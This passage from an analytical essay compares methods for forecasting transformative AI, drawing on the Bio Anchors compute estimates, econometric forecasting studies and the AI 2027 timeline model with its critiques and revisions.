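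This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. Suppose someone had made the same argument in 2000 and reached the same requirement for the methods of that year. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, that requirement would have fallen 100-fold by 2020. The 2000 and 2020 estimates can't both be right, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the later one.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the "seconds" anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet AGI. This doesn't follow, because the horizon in Bio Anchors is the time a model waits for feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models get most of their training feedback almost immediately, yet the best ones can now complete tasks that take a person a week. If anything, short training horizons look more useful than Cotra expected.

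A fairer test of a hypothesis is whether developers have passed its compute requirement without producing transformative AI. The largest runs of 2025 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms were 243 times as efficient as in 2020, so those runs were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. The table extends this figure at a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Year within reach |
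|---|---|---|
| Lifetime Anchor | 10^28 | 2024 |
| Short Horizon | 10^31 | 2027 |
| Genome Anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 2029 |
| Medium Horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2030 |
| Long Horizon | 10^38 | 2034 |
| Evolution Anchor | 10^41 | 2037 |

The later dates are not realistic. If spending on the largest run started at $1 billion in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold a year, it would exceed $5 trillion in 2034 and nearly equal today's annual world output in 2037.

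So far, only the Lifetime Anchor has had a real test. Developers seem to have passed its median without producing transformative AI, which counts against the lower half of its range. But Cotra gave that hypothesis only 5 percent of the weight. The same test of the Short Horizon hypothesis, which she gave 20 percent, should come within about a year.

Even if transformative AI arrives in 2030, anyone checking the Bio Anchors estimate of required computation will need an agreed way to convert 2030 computation into its 2020 equivalent. Over ten years, the difference between 2.1-fold and 3.0-fold algorithmic progress a year compounds to a factor of 35, about half the distance between the Short and Medium Horizon medians on a logarithmic scale.

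## Whether adding variables makes forecasts more accurate

The 2025 update of the Takeoff Speeds model moved its forecast date by ten years without adding a variable. Even when a forecast fails because it omitted a variable, adding that variable often doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because the forecaster then has to predict the variable too.

### When an extra variable helps

In the model y = a + G × z, leaving out z causes an average error of G × (m* − m), where m is the old mean of z and m* is the new one. If the forecaster includes z and predicts that it will average f, the error becomes

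G × (m* − f)

Including z therefore reduces the average error only if f is closer to the new mean than the old mean is. Hendry and Mizon derive this condition for systems with many variables.

In the earlier example, y = 2 + 0.5z and the mean of z rises from 4 to 10, so a forecast that omits z is 3 too low. Predicting a mean of 7 for z halves the error. Predicting 16 makes the forecast 3 too high, which is no better than omitting z, and predicting 18 or 2 is worse. If the mean of z stays at 4, including z can't lower the average error, and any prediction other than 4 raises it.

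A forecaster who knows which way z will move can misjudge how far by a wide margin and still make the forecast more accurate. Dupree and West expected American energy use to grow 3.6 percent a year, but it grew about 1.2 percent. If efficiency caused the whole gap, any allowance for it of less than 4.8 percentage points a year would have brought their growth rate closer to the truth. An allowance of just 1 point would have lowered their forecast for 2000 from 201 exajoules to about 154, closer to the actual figure of 103. An adjustment in the wrong direction would have made the forecast worse, whatever its size.

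### Why a simpler model can win after a shift

Hendry and Clements (2001) argue in *Economic Forecasting* that even variables that determine the outcome "cannot be proved" to improve forecasts if the economy can shift. Suppose z stays at 4 but the constant in the example rises from 2 to 5, so y rises from 4 to 7. A forecaster who includes z and predicts it perfectly still forecasts 4 for y, which is 3 too low every year until someone re-estimates the model. A forecaster who always predicts last year's value of y is 3 too low once and then right on average.

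The simple method is more accurate here because making a new forecast each year lets it adapt to the shift, which a single thirty-year forecast made beforehand can't do. Hendry and Clements cite a comparison with the Norwegian central bank's model in which crude extrapolations were more accurate up to a year ahead, but less accurate than the bank's model at three years. The extrapolations had less bias but larger random errors, and the random errors mattered more at the longer horizon.

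Causal variables would help if economic data had stable averages and a stable spread after adjustments such as using growth rates instead of levels. A well-tested causal model would then forecast best on average. Because the data are stable in some periods but not in others, Hendry and Clements expect comparisons of forecasting methods to give mixed results.

### Comparisons of simple and complex methods

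Craig and colleagues cite Huss's study of forecasts by American electricity utilities from 1972 to 1982. Some utilities used econometric models, which estimate from past data how demand responds to prices and incomes. These models did not beat trend extrapolation and judgement in any sector. The period included both oil shocks, so one might have expected models that include prices to have an advantage.

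Armstrong (1978), in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, surveyed 21 econometrics experts. Ninety-five percent believed econometric methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts than other methods, and 72 percent believed more complex econometric methods were more accurate than simpler ones. Armstrong reviewed 41 published studies and found little support for either belief.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* tested three models on American air travel from 1963 to 1968, using only information available beforehand. The results favoured causal models over naive ones, with a larger advantage when conditions changed more. This seems to contradict Hendry and Clements, but the two may concern different kinds of change. A causal model that includes income can account for a rise in incomes, but not for a change in how people respond to income. The test was also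 small, covering only six years of one market.

In 1994 the US Energy Information Administration switched to a forecasting model that represented many individual technologies and let them improve over time. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, found no clear improvement after the switch in forecasts three, five or seven years ahead.

The new model had little error to reduce, however, because forecasts up to nine years ahead were already off by only about 2 percent on average. Roughly half of that error came from yearly fluctuations that neither model tried to predict. O'Neill and Desai also chose a period without a major energy crisis, from 1982 on. Hendry and Mizon's condition implies that extra variables shouldn't reduce the average error much if those variables haven't shifted.

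*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past dates, against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from structured surveys of experts and from four simple models, which predict cost from either cumulative production or time. The technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of equipment for making hydrogen from water.

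CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* compares cost forecasts made by experts and by models. The models' 90 percent ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, even though the experts could consider anything they thought relevant, including government policy. The forecasts covered ten years at most, so the result may not hold over longer periods.

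Cost forecasts from both the experts and the models were too high for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because of structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. If so, the models omitted an important factor and were still more accurate than the experts, who could have considered it.

### Errors that cancel out

In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future published a forecast of American energy use that was almost exactly right for 1980. Craig and colleagues explain that its steady growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the years after the oil embargo, which the forecasters had not anticipated. The two errors had cancelled out by 1980, but the forecast for 2000, 141 exajoules, was 37 percent too high.

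The forecast was too low for 1970 but about right for 1980. Someone who noticed the 1970 error might have raised the growth rate, which would have made the 1980 forecast less accurate. Checking only the 1980 figure would have given them no reason to look for a missing variable.

O'Neill and Desai found the same problem in the government's forecasts. At horizons of 10 to 13 years, energy use was off by only about 4 percent on average. But the forecasts of GDP were too high by more than 15 percent, and the forecasts of energy use per dollar of GDP were too low by a similar amount. Suppose that GDP is 18 percent too high and energy use per dollar is 18 percent too low. The forecast of total energy use is then only 3 percent too low:

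1.18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.97

If the forecaster corrects only GDP, the total becomes 18 percent too low. Hendry and Mizon's condition therefore applies only when the rest of the model is right on average. A forecaster who fixes one omission in a model with several can make the forecast worse, even if the fix is perfect.

### Assumptions and methods

William Ascher, a political scientist, compared decades of American forecasts in his 1978 book *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners*. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy depends more on its core assumptions than on its method, and that forecasters often keep using outdated assumptions, which he called "assumption drag". After oil prices rose in 1979 and 1980, most analysts expected them to keep rising, but by 1986 prices had fallen to less than half their 1981 level.

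A complicated method can add little. A large energy study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis took several years and cost millions of dollars, but Craig and colleagues report that Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's main input assumptions.

Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, recommends starting with a broad list of possible influences and then including only some of them in the model. He warns that poorly understood factors can add error and make the remaining uncertainty harder to assess. By this standard, the long list of variables missing from compute-based AI forecasts is a good starting point for choosing which few to add.

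### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with a set of forecasting models. The forecasters argued that 2027 was plausible, though none of them had it as their median date.

One model extrapolated the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, starting from 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose a horizon at which AI could do all the coding at an AI company, far faster and more cheaply than people. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Each gave about 40 percent weight to a constant doubling time and about 40 percent to one that keeps getting shorter. The model then added a speed-up from AI's contribution to research.

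The computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of these models in June 2025. He mainly objected that the models' structure largely determined their results, and that little data supported that structure. The following table illustrates the problem, assuming that the first doubling takes four months and that a month has 167 working hours.

| Starting time horizon | Target | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
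|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 40 | 26 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 65 | 33 |
| 15 seconds | 1.5 months | 64 | 33 |
| 15 seconds | 10 years | 89 | 36 |

The choice of curve affects the forecast more than the measurements do. If the doublings keep getting shorter, the starting point and the target don't matter much, because the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months regardless of either.

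titotal fitted two curves to METR's time horizons, both faster than exponential and with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted closely, so the data weren't enough to tell which was right, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal also objected that the model treated the starting horizon as exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had wide error bars.

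Lifland read a draft of the criticism, accepted some of its points and promised to correct the description of the model, but disagreed about methods. The AI Futures Project argues that doublings get shorter because skills carry over from shorter projects to longer ones, which doesn't depend on its curve fitting the data best. Also, an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. These are reasonable arguments that growth speeds up at some point, but they don't establish when the speedup starts or how much each doubling shortens.

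The December 2025 model is also sensitive to the assumption that successive doublings get shorter. With its default settings, it forecast that AI would automate all coding in the early 2030s, but one user who removed this assumption got 2042. Adding equations for experiments and research taste didn't make the forecast less dependent on it.

### How the forecasts changed

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measured quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, automating coding would take 35 months, until March 2028.

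| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | Automated coding | March 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coding | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coding | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The December model gave dates about three years later than its predecessor, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By November 2026 they estimated, from METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was already making progress there 1.7 times as fast. If that estimate is right, the December revision probably went too far.

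Even so, including AI's contribution to research seems to have helped. A model that omits it, such as Bio Anchors, in effect assumes a speed-up of 1. Any forecast between 1 and 2.4 would have met Hendry and Mizon's condition, because it would have been closer to 1.7 than 1 is. The AI Futures Model's central forecast in August was too low, but it was above 1.

This is one company and one disputed estimate, and it doesn't show that the November date is right. The forecasters were right to respond to new evidence, but moving their dates later and then earlier by several years within twenty months shows how weakly the earlier evidence constrained their forecasts.

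### Comparison with simple extrapolation

In a later exchange, titotal asked the AI Futures Project to test its new model against data. METR's simple exponential trend had fit the data for nearly a year, while the acceleration in the AI 2027 model had not appeared. Growth since then has been faster than METR's long-run trend, so the accuracy of a simple extrapolation depends on which trend it extends.

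GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of 214 minutes. The table projects this forward to 20 November 2026, the date of METR's update, using the doubling times METR published in January.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 43 hours |
| Since 2023, each doubling 10% shorter | 131 days at first | 66 hours |
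| Since 2024 | 89 days | 139 hours |

The best models can now do tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. The trend since 2023, which uses no variables except time, was therefore almost exactly right. But a forecaster in January had no strong reason to choose it over the other two simple trends, which differ by a factor of seven. The choice of starting year is also a core assumption, though it is easier to see than one hidden in a simulation.

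The result doesn't rule out that doubling times are getting shorter either. Measurements of such long time horizons can easily be off by a factor of two, so 43 and 66 hours are both consistent with the result. Over 15 months, the simple curve and the more complicated one are still too close to tell apart.

Extrapolation also can't show what a given time horizon means for AI research. If the best 80 percent time horizon is now 8 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach Jurkovic's target around May 2028 and Lifland's around April 2030. This two-year gap comes from a judgement about real coding work, and more trend data won't resolve it.

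### A better date or a better account of the risks

A model with more variables may give a more accurate central date, though the evidence for this is mixed at best. It can also show what would make the date wrong, which can be useful even if the date is no more accurate than one from extrapolating a straight line.

In the 1960s, planners at Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios in which a few oil-producing countries gained much more power over the market. Craig and colleagues report that the scenarios made managers more alert to surprises and helped the company respond faster to the 1973 embargo, even though the managers didn't know in advance when it would happen.

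In California in 2000 and 2001, by contrast, the state's forecasts of peak electricity demand were generally within 5 percent, but they gave no warning of the blackouts, which were caused by problems with supply. A dry winter reduced hydroelectric power from neighbouring states, many power stations shut down at once, and flaws in the new rules let suppliers manipulate the market. Almost nobody had expected these problems to occur together.

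Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute slowdowns is an AI example of the second use. Even readers who doubt its forecast of a four-year delay in AI reaching month-long tasks can learn from it that spending on compute after 2028 is worth watching, which they couldn't learn from the trend line alone.

A range of dates from such a model can be misleading, because it covers only the uncertainties that the modeller chose to vary. When the AI 2027 model held the starting time horizon at 15 minutes, its simulated dates didn't reflect the uncertainty in that measurement. Comparing several models doesn't fully solve this. Ascher warns that forecasts can agree and still be unreliable, since they may share the same blind spots. Bio Anchors, the Takeoff Speeds model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all leave out training data, so even if they agreed on a date, their agreement would not be evidence about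 the risk of a data shortage.
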